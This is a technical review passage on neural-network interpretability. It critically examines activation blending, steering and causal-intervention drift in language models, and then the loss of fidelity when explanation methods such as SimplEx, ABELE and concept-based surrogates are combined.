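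### Blending two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured what such a morph does to a model's output. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer, *A* for one prompt and *B* for the other. Then they ran the first prompt again with the blend $A + \alpha(B - A)$ in place of *A*, for 50 values of *α* from 0 to 1. If *F*(*X*) is the activation after the last layer when *X* goes in, the output has moved by

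$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert.$$

They plotted $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, which is 0 at *A* and 1 at *B*. If blending the activations blended their effects in the same proportion, this relative distance would rise in a straight line.

One test used Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and two prompts, "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". The model's top prediction was "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. As *α* rose, the output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Two other pairs of dissimilar prompts showed the same pattern, and the model's preference between the two predicted words followed a similar curve. For three pairs of similar prompts, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the relative distance rose almost in a straight line.

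Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the output barely responds to small changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. The flat stretches and the jump support this well. They also conclude that similar prompts lie in the same region, but the evidence for this is weaker. Dividing by *d*(1) makes every curve end at 1, so a straight line shows that the output changed evenly, but not how much it changed. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

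They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts. The typical curve was nearly straight in networks with random weights and grew sharper with training and with model size, so the jumps are something that models learn. They saw similar results in several other families of models, but not in Gemma. In this larger test even *α* = 1 is a synthetic case, because the second prompt's last activation sits among the first prompt's other words. (The house prompts differ only in the last word, so there *α* = 1 reproduces an ordinary run.)

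### Halfway from Monday to Thursday

When there is a jump, most blends act like one endpoint or the other, but some blends act like neither. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found this with days of the week. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop.

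Researchers moved a language model's activation from the average for one day of the week to the average for another, either along a straight line or along a smooth curve fitted through all seven averages. On the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any single day.

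Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is far from every day, and not much closer to some than to others. It is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from Saturday, the farthest day. The midpoint along the circle is 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday, and 2 from Saturday. "Halfway from Monday to Thursday" might mean an even chance of either day, or a day in between, but the straight midpoint may not represent either of these.

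The same held for months, letters and ages. For ages, distances along the fitted curve correlated at 0.999 with distances along a matching curve through the model's outputs, while straight-line distances between activations correlated at only 0.36. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports that steering in a straight line pushed a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, and that steering along a curve kept them closer to it.

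The fitted curve has the same role as a generator does for images, and the same weakness. No question has an answer between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the points between them are estimates from the fit. Orderly answers along the curve show that those points are plausible, but not that the model moves along the curve when it works out what day comes four days after Monday.

### Interventions that leave the natural activations behind

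In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) checked whether three common methods produce activations unlike those that real inputs produce. Mean-difference patching shifts an activation by the difference between the average activations of two conditions. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, and this approximation replaces the original. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new coordinates for the activation space, with a separate group of coordinates for each variable, and then swaps one group between two runs.

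Grant and colleagues measured the drift with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the drift was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations, which served as the baseline. They add that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

Some drift is unavoidable when activations are spliced. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*, taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, 1.41*r* from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that avoid this are boxes aligned with the axes.

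Drift can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and the drift *v* satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the layer's result is the same. Drift in a coordinate also leaves the output unchanged if later layers use only the coordinate's sign and that sign stays the same. But whether drift does harm depends on the claim, because drift that doesn't change the final answer can still alter the steps that lead to it, which would undermine a claim about those steps.

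The harmful kind switches on what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs. Their example is a circuit that takes four numbers and computes three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is their sum, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a class B activation is supposed to turn it into class A.

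| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
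| Midpoint of the two natural As: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both shifted activations get the label A, but the first gets it entirely because of $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation. That result therefore doesn't show what makes a natural activation an A, though it may seem to.

Grant and colleagues then move the shifted activation to the nearest blend of natural class A activations. The label A disappears, which they take to confirm that the label came from the drift. The last row of the table, which isn't in their paper, is a reason for more caution. The nearest blend is the exact midpoint of the two natural As, and the circuit gives that midpoint the same score as a B, so the label could disappear because the midpoint is a bad blend. The second shifted activation also loses its label in the same move, even though it got that label through $u_1$, a unit that a natural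 A also uses.

Harm can also go undetected. In an extended version of the circuit, the answer also depends on a signal from the context. The shifted activation gets the label A when the signal is below 0.75 and a third label when it is above, but natural activations never get that third label while the signal is below 1. An experimenter who tried only signals below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. Ruling out such harm would require testing every possible context, which Grant and colleagues call infeasible.

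### A penalty for drifting

Their remedy applies while DAS is learning its coordinates. For each patched activation $\hat h$, they collect natural activations that already have the values the patch is meant to produce, and average them to get a target $\bar h$. The training objective then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac12\lVert \hat h - \bar h \rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, \bar h)\right),$$

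where the first term rewards patches that produce the right output and the bracket pulls them towards the target. On a language model with seven billion parameters, small values of *ε* reduced the drift without reducing the accuracy of the patches.

The paper also reports a variant trained with the penalty alone, on a small network with artificial data. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting coordinates worked better on classes held out of training, and across 30 runs, the amount of drift accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. This is the best evidence in the paper that drift does practical harm, though it comes from a toy setting.

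However, the target is itself a blend. In the circuit above, the average of the natural As is the midpoint that scores 0. The term for the right output would counteract such a target, but it could do so through a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing drift doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and that they have no general way to tell harmful drift from harmless drift.

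### Lookalikes with the right statistics

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give strong evidence that a synthetic activation isn't safe just because it has the same statistics as natural ones. (Grant and Wurgaft are among the co-authors, so these studies aren't fully independent.) The team made two kinds of synthetic activation. Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation, which preserves every coordinate's mean and variance. Gaussian activations come from a bell-shaped distribution that also preserves the correlations between coordinates.

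Natural activations usually get a little longer as they pass through a layer, while Gaussian lookalikes often shrink. At each model's best layer, a threshold on this change in length separated the two with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B. (AUROC is the chance that a test ranks a random natural activation above a random lookalike, so 0.5 is guessing.) In Qwen's last layer, the AUROC was 0.478.

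A test on pairs of activations gave more consistent results. Finlayson and colleagues moved along a circle through two activations, which keeps the length constant, and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed. The speed rose to a peak between two natural activations, much like the jump that Janiak and colleagues saw, but generally not between two lookalikes. The height of the peak separated natural pairs from lookalike pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996.

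They interpret the low-speed areas as basins that the layers pull nearby activations towards. As evidence, they found that lookalikes behaved increasingly like natural activations as they passed through more layers. If this interpretation is right, fluent output is poor evidence that a blend was natural, because the model may have pulled the blend into a nearby basin and produced a sentence that reflects that basin.

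Steering also works better when the activation is moved to a chosen point, such as the bottom of a basin. To steer from English to Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On general web text, the model's top choice was then Chinese for 77.9% of tokens, compared with 74.8% with the best fixed strength. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model the activation space as thousands of local regions and steer by blending an activation with a region's centre. In most of their tests, this worked better than steering with features from sparse autoencoders. Both results concern control, and being able to control an activation doesn't necessarily show how the model handles ordinary text.

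Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as largely exploratory. Some of the experiments removed the preceding text. The researchers also expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of one word in slightly different contexts.

### Equal drift, different effects

When an intervention changes a model's output, the cause may be the information inserted or merely the disturbance to the model's activations. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used a control to distinguish these causes when studying how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer it has given. They suspected that the model stores a confidence signal at the line break right after the answer, before it reaches the request for a rating.

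One experiment replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, and the model's stated confidence fell to the lowest class. The experiment then restored the original activation at a single token in a single layer. At layer 25, restoring the activation at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered −1.4%, effectively none. Yet replacing the answer's vectors had barely changed the direction of either activation, as each had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its original, where 1 means the same direction.

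This rules out the idea that any shift of that size, at any nearby token, would change the rating. But the line break could still be a more sensitive place, where almost any change would have an effect. Another of their experiments addresses this possibility by transplanting line-break activations between questions. Activations from questions with the opposite confidence moved the rating towards that of the donor question, beyond the disruption caused by activations from questions with the same confidence.

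Cosine similarity is a blunt measure here, because natural activations for different questions mostly had similarities between 0.997 and 1. A change could carry everything that distinguishes one question from another and barely affect the score. Kumaran and colleagues also point out that their interventions moved activations no further than natural activations differ from each other, but any straight-line blend of two natural activations passes that kind of test if the test measures distance. On the circle of real inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart, and the blend halfway between them is only 0.71 from each, even though it lies off the circle. The restored activation is natural in itself, but it sits among activations from the blotted-out answer, and a measurement at one token can't detect that the two have been combined.

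*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a different control. It adds a random vector of the same length at the same place, so only the direction differs. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the steering direction, and probably to most others the model uses, so the model may barely respond to it. If steering has a larger effect than the random vector, the direction matters, but the steered activation could still be one that no text would produce.

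## Why is fidelity lost when different kinds of explanation are combined?

Different kinds of explanation give different information about a prediction. Similar examples show which earlier patients a medical model treats like the present one. An attribution shows which measurements raised the score, and a counterfactual shows what change would have reversed the prediction. A concept-based explanation describes the prediction through properties that people can name, such as the stage of a tumour. A doctor may want all of these, so researchers have built methods that supply several at once, but the combination can be less faithful than its parts.

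### How a combination loses fidelity

Combined methods usually work in stages, and errors from each stage carry over into the next. Suppose the classifier gives a generator's reconstructions the same label as the originals for 95% of images, a decision tree matches the classifier on 90% of images, and a simplified rule matches the tree on 90%. The rule may then disagree with the classifier's labels for the originals on as many as 5 + 10 + 10 = 25% of images. Some errors may cancel out, but reaching the right label through two mistakes does little to make the rule a better explanation.

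The parts of a combined explanation may also describe different things. For example, "The model treats you like a patient who died" joins a fact about the model to a fact from hospital records. A third part might come from a surrogate, such as a decision tree, and describe the tree rather than the model. All three parts may be true without explaining how the model reached its prediction.

Finally, readers tend to trust an explanation more when its parts agree, but agreement is independent evidence only if the parts could have gone wrong separately. Suppose three outputs each point to the same wrong feature 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.8% of cases. If all three inherit their errors from one surrogate, they always agree, and they are wrong together in 20% of cases.

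### Explaining a patient as a mixture of other patients

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, which combines real examples with feature scores. The user chooses a set of examples, called the corpus, and SimplEx describes a new input as a weighted mixture of them.

The simplest approach would be to mix the inputs themselves, but the weights would then mean little. For a neural network *f*, the output for a mixture generally differs from the mixture of the outputs:

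$$f\Big(\sum_c w_c\, x_c\Big) \neq \sum_c w_c\, f(x_c)$$

The blends of two ships that a classifier labelled "plane" are an example. SimplEx avoids the problem by splitting the model into two parts. An encoder *e* turns the input into a latent vector $h = e(x)$, and a linear output layer *A* turns that vector into scores. In many networks the last layer already has this form. Because *A* is linear,

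$$A\Big(\sum_c w_c\, h_c\Big) = \sum_c w_c\, A h_c.$$

If a new patient's latent vector is 70% one patient's and 30% another's, the model's score for the new patient is the same mixture of their scores, because only a linear layer follows. This holds even if no real patient would produce the mixed vector. If the vectors were mixed at an earlier layer, this would not be guaranteed, since the later layers could process the mixture in unexpected ways.

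SimplEx finds weights that are zero or more, add up to one, and bring the mixture as close as possible to the real vector *h*. The distance that remains is the residual:

$$r = \Big\lVert h - \sum_c w_c\, h_c \Big\rVert$$

The output error is at most *r* times the norm of *A*, which is the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch a vector.

### The same residual can matter or not

Suppose a corpus has two examples with latent vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a test input has the vector (3, 1.5). Every mixture has the form $(4w,\ 4 - 4w)$. The mixture closest to the test vector has *w* = 0.6875, so the weights are 0.6875 and 0.3125 and the mixture is (2.75, 1.25). It differs from the test vector by (0.25, 0.25), which gives a residual of about 0.354. The table shows what happens with two possible output layers.

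| Output layer | First corpus example | Second corpus example | Test input | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 4 | −4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

With the output layer (1, −1), the mixture reproduces the output exactly, because the missing part adds the same amount to both entries and the layer takes their difference. With (1, 1), the mixture gives 4 instead of 4.5. Both output layers have a norm of √2 and the residual has a norm of 0.354, so the error in either case is at most 1.414 × 0.354 = 0.5. The error with (1, 1) equals this maximum.

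Both corpus examples score 4 with (1, 1), so every mixture of them does too. If the model approved only inputs that scored above 4.2, it would approve the test input but reject any mixture of these two examples used to explain it. A small residual therefore limits the error, but the missing part may still have mattered to the decision.

The guarantee also covers only raw scores. Suppose the usual S-shaped curve converts the output with (1, −1) into a probability. The test input's probability is then 0.82, but mixing the probabilities of the two corpus examples in the same proportions gives 0.68. A reader who sees percentages next to the weights may try to combine them this way.

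Even when the residual is zero, more than one set of weights can fit. Crabbé and colleagues give the example of a corpus whose third vector lies halfway between the other two. A test vector that is 75% the first example and 25% the second is also exactly half the first and half the third. The weights are guaranteed to be unique if no corpus vector is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to one, but this condition limits the corpus to one more example than the latent vector has entries. The latent vectors in their two main networks had 50 entries, so the limit was 51 examples, but the corpora in their accuracy tests contained 100 patients and 1,000 digits.

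### How accurate is the mixture?

Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on a network that predicts death from prostate cancer and on one that recognises handwritten digits. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. With five corpus examples per input, SimplEx reached values close to 1 for both the latent vectors and the outputs. Averaging the nearest neighbours was less accurate, especially when the average included irrelevant ones. A third method, the representer theorem, had an R² of about −7 on digits, but the comparison was unequal because the method assumes access to the whole training set and the researchers gave it only the corpus.

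This is good evidence that the mixtures lose little on these two tasks, at least when the test inputs resemble the corpus. Crabbé and colleagues also used the residual to detect inputs that don't resemble it. They built the mixtures from a corpus of American patients and tested them on 100 other American patients and 100 British ones, who tended to be older and at earlier stages of the disease. Sorting the patients by residual picked out the British ones more reliably than the nearest-neighbour methods did. When they repeated the test with handwritten letters among digits, SimplEx did about as well as those methods.

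The choice of corpus can change what a reader concludes even when the model and its prediction stay the same. In one case, the model trained on American data misclassified a British patient. The American corpus produced a mixture of very similar patients, all correctly classified, which would reassure a doctor. The mixture from a British corpus gave the most weight to a patient the model had misclassified. Crabbé and colleagues say that only the British mixture matters for a British patient. That is sensible advice about whether to trust the prediction, but the warning came from the corpus patients' recorded outcomes, which the model did not use in its calculation for the new patient.

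### The straight path returns

The mixture shows which patients the model treats as similar, but not which of their features make them so. For this, SimplEx uses the Integrated Jacobian, a version of Integrated Gradients that attributes a change in the latent vector instead of a change in the output. With a baseline input $x^0$, feature *i* of corpus example *c* gets

$$j_i^c = (x_i^c - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0 + t(x^c - x^0)\big)\,dt.$$

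This is a vector, so SimplEx reduces it to a number by measuring how far it points in the direction of the total change from the baseline's latent vector $h^0$ to the test input's:

$$p_i^c = \frac{\langle h - h^0,\ j_i^c\rangle}{\lVert h - h^0\rVert^2}$$

If the mixture is exact, the numbers $w_c\,p_i^c$ add up to 1 over all features and corpus examples.

SimplEx computes the weights without mixing inputs, but it does mix them when it computes the feature scores. It follows a straight line in input space from a baseline to the corpus example. The baseline is a black image for digits and the average patient for cancer data. Crabbé and colleagues used 200 steps along this line, and only the last is the corpus example itself.

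The circle example shows that feature scores can mislead even when the mixture is perfect. Suppose the encoder has a single latent entry, equal to the score of the model *g* with the bump inside the circle. Let *A* be the baseline, and let *B* be both the corpus example and the test input. The weight is then 1 and the residual is 0, so the mixture is perfect. The feature scores add up to 1, but they are 3.83 and −2.83. On real inputs the encoder treats the two features equally, so scores of 0.5 each would describe it.

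When Crabbé and colleagues derive the feature scores, they also assume that the mixture is good enough to ignore the residual. In the worked case with vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) and a baseline at (0, 0), the scores would add up to 0.9. The missing 0.1 belongs to no feature of either example, so a display of coloured features would leave it out.

To test the scores, they blackened the highest-scoring pixels in 500 corpus images and measured how much the residual grew. It grew more than with pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients when only a few were blackened, and the two methods did equally well when many were. This supports using the scores to rank pixels by their importance for reconstructing latent vectors. However, the test favored the scores, because Integrated Gradients ranks pixels by their effect on the output, and the blackened digits may fall outside the data distribution.

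### What ten clinicians thought

Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians one explanation. The model predicted that a patient, "Joe", would die of prostate cancer, and SimplEx represented him as 66% "Bill", who had died of it, and 34% "Max", who had survived. The clinicians then rated five statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
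| Equal weights would lose valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients more or less similar | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians should be able to choose the patients in the corpus | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had not died of his cancer, this would cast doubt on the prediction for Joe | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The study had no comparison group and collected clinicians' opinions rather than testing whether they understood the model better. They most liked the feature scores, the part that depends on synthetic inputs.

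The last answer shows how easily people combine facts about different objects. If Bill had survived, the trained model would still place Joe where it does and predict the same outcome. Bill's survival would give a doctor a useful reason to doubt the prediction, but it wouldn't reveal anything new about how the model works.

### ABELE: several outputs from one autoencoder

SimplEx reports at least one of its losses. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) proposes a longer chain called ABELE, in which losses are harder to see. ABELE explains one image at a time and works with any image classifier. It shows the user exemplars (synthetic images with the same label), counter-exemplars (synthetic images with another label that the original can morph into), and a heat map. These are based on rules from a decision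 tree.

All of these depend on an adversarial autoencoder, which has an encoder, a generator that the paper calls a decoder, and a discriminator that learns to reject latent vectors unlike those of real images.

| Stage | What ABELE does | Where it can lose fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Turns the image into a latent vector | The vector may omit details that the classifier uses |
| Neighbourhood | Searches for nearby latent vectors with the same label and with other labels, and drops those the discriminator rejects | The discriminator may reject the very images that would expose a fault |
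| Labelling | Draws each vector as an image and runs the classifier on it | The labels are exact, but they belong to the drawings |
| Rules | Trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the latent vectors | The tree's boundaries may differ from the classifier's |
| Exemplars | Generates random latent vectors that satisfy a rule, and draws them | The rule guarantees the tree's label, which may differ from the classifier's |
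| Heat map | Takes the median difference between the image and its exemplars at each pixel | The calculation doesn't measure the classifier's sensitivity to the pixel |

The loss at the encoding stage can be large. The autoencoder's typical error per pixel was 43.6 on test images of handwritten digits. On small colour photographs it was 20.3 for training images and 45.1 for test images. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they usually do, the errors on test images were more than a sixth of the full range.

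The heat map inherits this error directly. With $\tilde{x}$ for an exemplar, the score of pixel *i* is

$$s_i = \text{median}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

Suppose a classifier uses only one pixel in the corner, and the generator draws every image accurately but makes each pixel 20 units too dark. The heat map then gives every pixel a score of 20, so it doesn't show which pixel the classifier uses. A score of zero is also ambiguous. The image may match its exemplars at that pixel because the classifier requires it, or because the generator always draws that pixel the same way.

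Guidotti and colleagues report that ABELE beat earlier methods on fidelity, among other measures, on three image datasets. Even if the tree matched the classifier perfectly, that wouldn't show that the heat map is faithful, because once the exemplars exist, the heat map is made without the tree or the classifier. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), which applies ABELE to skin lesions, acknowledges that the method's effectiveness depends on the quality of the encoder and decoder.

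The shared autoencoder also makes the outputs agree. If it has learned to change ears and muzzles together, the exemplars of a cat will have a cat's muzzle and the counter-exemplars a dog's, even when the classifier uses only the ears. A viewer may take the two sets of images as independent evidence that the muzzle matters, although the muzzle differs in both only because the autoencoder changes it along with the ears.

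### Linking a highlighted part to a training image

Explanations that use real training images don't need a generator. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) draw a box around an important part of the image being explained and another around a matching part of a training image. They object that SimplEx doesn't highlight parts of the image being explained and that it is computationally difficult to use beyond simple data such as handwritten digits.

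The main algorithm uses the grid of latent vectors in a network's last convolutional layer, where each vector describes one region of the image. It takes the region that an attribution method ranks highest, retrieves the 50 training images nearest to the whole image, and searches them for the region with the most similar vector. A threshold excludes regions that mattered little to the training image's own classification. A second algorithm works with other kinds of network by cutting images into patches and hiding all but one patch at a time.

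Kenny and colleagues describe the matching region as the place where the network learned the feature. Similarity alone doesn't establish this, because a network can place two images close together without having learned from either. The search also returns the closest match among the permitted regions, however poor, without showing the viewer the remaining difference.

They tested the link to training directly by blacking out regions of the training images that the method rated as important, training the network further on these images, and checking how its accuracy on intact test images changed. With patches, accuracy on bird photographs fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they blacked out random regions. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, accuracy was 65.7% with the chosen regions blacked out and 68.4% with random ones. The chosen regions therefore matter more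 to the network than random ones do, especially for birds. But this result covers thousands of regions at once, so it can't confirm that the network learned a particular feature from the one region shown in an explanation.

A user study with 163 participants tested whether the boxes change how people judge the classifier. Each person saw 24 misclassified photographs, each with a similar training image, and rated whether the label was correct on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the explanations had boxes. The photographs came in two sets, and with boxes the average rating was 1.93 for one set and 1.77 for the other, a statistically reliable difference. However, this compares different photographs, and people tended to rate the first set higher anyway.

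The more relevant comparison covers four photographs in that set that people had found ambiguous, such as a pie decorated with lemons that the network labelled "lemon". Boxes raised their average rating from 2.83 to 3.04. Kenny and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, since the boxes drew attention to real lemons. However, they chose the subset after seeing the ratings, and the p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The study also measured how convincing people found the label, and a box that drew attention to the lemons would make it just as convincing if the network had relied on the plate.

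### Attributions and counterfactuals as necessity and sufficiency

Two parts of an explanation can disagree because they measure different things. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) relate attribution and counterfactual methods through necessity and sufficiency. A feature value is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the output, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the output while everything else varies. They argue that counterfactual methods focus on necessity and attribution methods mostly on sufficiency.

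They use a model with three features, each 0 or 1, that answers "yes" when $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \ge 0.5$. It answers "yes" to three of the eight possible inputs: (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Counting all eight inputs equally gives:

| Feature value | Necessity: "yes" inputs with this value where changing it gives "no" | Sufficiency: inputs with this value that get "yes" |
|---|---|---|
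| $x_1 = 1$ | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| $x_3 = 1$ | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

These shares depend on which inputs one counts. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always had the same value in real cases, then every real input with $x_2 = 1$ would get "yes", and the sufficiency of $x_2$ would rise from 50% to 100% without any change to the model. The dispute over on-data and off-data Shapley values therefore applies here too. Mothilal and colleagues assume for simplicity that any feature can change independently of the others, which is the off-data choice.

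One study used counterfactuals to test feature attributions on three datasets about income and credit. To measure a feature's necessity, it let a counterfactual method change only that feature and counted how often the prediction could be reversed. To measure sufficiency, it let the method change everything except that feature. The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the datasets, the method found more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any one of the top three.

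Three methods disagreed about which features mattered most to a model that predicts admission from hospital records with more than 200 features. LIME ranked the patient's main complaint first, SHAP ranked demographic details first, and DiCE, which produces varied counterfactuals, ranked measurements from the initial assessment first. An analyst's conclusion about the model could therefore depend on which method they chose.

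Mothilal and colleagues conclude that analysts should consult several methods because no single one gives a complete explanation. This is right when the methods answer different questions. If a lender accepts anyone with a high income or a guarantor, then for an applicant with both, the high income is sufficient for acceptance but not necessary, so a method that tests sufficiency and one that tests necessity can rate income differently without either being wrong. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed with each other about many features, as did the two counterfactual methods. Different aims cannot easily explain disagreement between methods of the same kind, and at least some of it probably comes from the synthetic inputs and approximations that each method uses.

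### Why averaging attributions doesn't settle the matter

Faced with conflicting attributions, an analyst might average them. If $a^*$ is the correct attribution, $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the outputs of *m* methods, and $\bar a$ is their average, then

$$\lVert \bar a - a^*\rVert^2 = \frac1m\sum_k \lVert a_k - a^*\rVert^2 - \frac1m\sum_k \lVert a_k - \bar a\rVert^2.$$

When explanations from several methods are averaged, the error of the average equals the methods' mean error minus their disagreement. The average's error is therefore never larger than the mean error, and averaging helps most when the methods have different errors. If they all use the same surrogate or the same straight path, their explanations differ little, and averaging removes almost none of the error they share.

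The average can still be much worse than the best method. For the bumpy circle model, the straight path gives (7.67, −5.67), and the path along the circle gives (1, 1), which correctly describes the model on real inputs. Their average is (4.33, −2.33), which only halves the straight path's error. Someone who could tell which path was right would have no reason to average.

The formula also does not apply when the methods measure different things, because there is then no single $a^*$. For the model that uses only the first of two identical features, the off-data Shapley values, (0.5, 0), correctly measure which feature the model uses, and the on-data values, (0.25, 0.25), correctly measure how informative each feature is. Their average, (0.375, 0.125), does not measure either of these.

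### Building a counterfactual from someone else's explanation

Other combinations apply an explanation of one input to another input. The medical method of Kelly and colleagues finds the pixel values that suffice for a positive label in one scan and uses them to guide changes to a negative scan. The explanation of the first scan and the new label of the second are both genuine.

However, the altered scan may become positive for a different reason from the real positive scan. Suppose that a classifier looks at the brightness *p* of a spot and the brightness *s* of its surroundings, and answers "positive" if *p* is above 0.8 or if *p* and *s* differ by more than 0.5. The positive scan has *p* = *s* = 0.9, so its spot alone is enough to make it positive. The negative scan has *p* = *s* = 0.1. As the method brightens the negative scan's spot towards 0.9, the label changes just above *p* = 0.6,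 because the spot then differs from its surroundings by more than 0.5. The positive scan has no contrast between the two. The counterfactual is valid and its guide is real, but a doctor who used the real scan to interpret it would think that the classifier had responded to the spot's brightness rather than its contrast.

Kelly and colleagues' method might rarely do this in practice. To check, researchers would have to test whether the reason for the label carries over from one scan to the other, as well as the label itself.

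### Surrogates that do the explaining themselves

Concept-based methods have the same gap between matching an output and explaining it. A typical method finds a few directions in a network's latent space for each class, illustrates each direction with pictures, and scores its importance. Researchers measure whether the result is faithful using a surrogate that computes the model's output from the concepts.

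Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that the surrogate should be about as simple as the reasoning expected of a reader. Otherwise, fidelity that appears to come from the explanation may come from the surrogate. They criticise two earlier measures on these grounds. The measure introduced with the ICE method rebuilds the network's latent vector from the concepts and passes it through the network's own final layer. The measure introduced with ConceptSHAP trains another small network, with a million adjustable numbers, to rebuild the vector. Neither measure uses the importance scores shown to the reader.

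Their own measure, SURF, predicts the score of class *i* by multiplying each concept's strength $P_{ik}$ by its importance $\alpha_{ik}$ and adding up:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, P_{ik}$$

It then compares the result with the model's output across all classes. One measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. This is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

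Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures on three explanations of an image classifier. The first was perfect by design, because its concepts and importance scores came from the weights of the classifier's final layer. The second kept those concepts but used random importance scores, and the third randomized both. The table shows how often each surrogate gave the classifier's top label, followed by its error in probabilities.

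| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Random concepts and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100%, error 0 | 100%, error 0 | 3.3%, error 0.88 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0%, error 0.87 | 9.0%, error 0.87 | 97.6%, error 0.13 |
| SURF | 100%, error 0 | 97.5%, error 0.86 | 1.3%, error 0.88 |

With its original training objective, the ConceptSHAP measure scored random concepts far above perfect ones, presumably because its trained network could recover the answer from them. With another objective, it did badly on all three explanations. The ICE measure detected random concepts but not random importance scores. SURF detected both, although comparing only the top labels would have missed the damage from random importance scores, since the top label still matched 97.5% of the time.

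This check guarantees SURF a perfect score on the perfect explanation, because that explanation and SURF's surrogate both have the form of a linear final layer. SURF's response to random importance scores is more informative.

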